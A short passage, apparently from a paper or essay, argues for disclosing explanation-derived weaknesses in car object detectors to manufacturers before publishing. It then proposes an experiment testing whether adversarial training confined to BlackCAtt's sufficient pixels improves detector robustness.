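Developers can use the same information to change their detector before anyone attacks it, though cars already on the road may keep the old weights for years. A researcher who finds such a mechanism should therefore tell the manufacturer before publishing, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws. The explanation would still be useful to defenders despite the delay.

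A simple experiment could test whether defenders can benefit from BlackCAtt as much as attackers do. Researchers could train one detector on attacks confined to the sufficient pixels and another on attacks confined to random regions of the same size on the same objects, then attack both with methods not used in training. If the first detector were more robust at the same clean accuracy, that would be a measured benefit for defenders.
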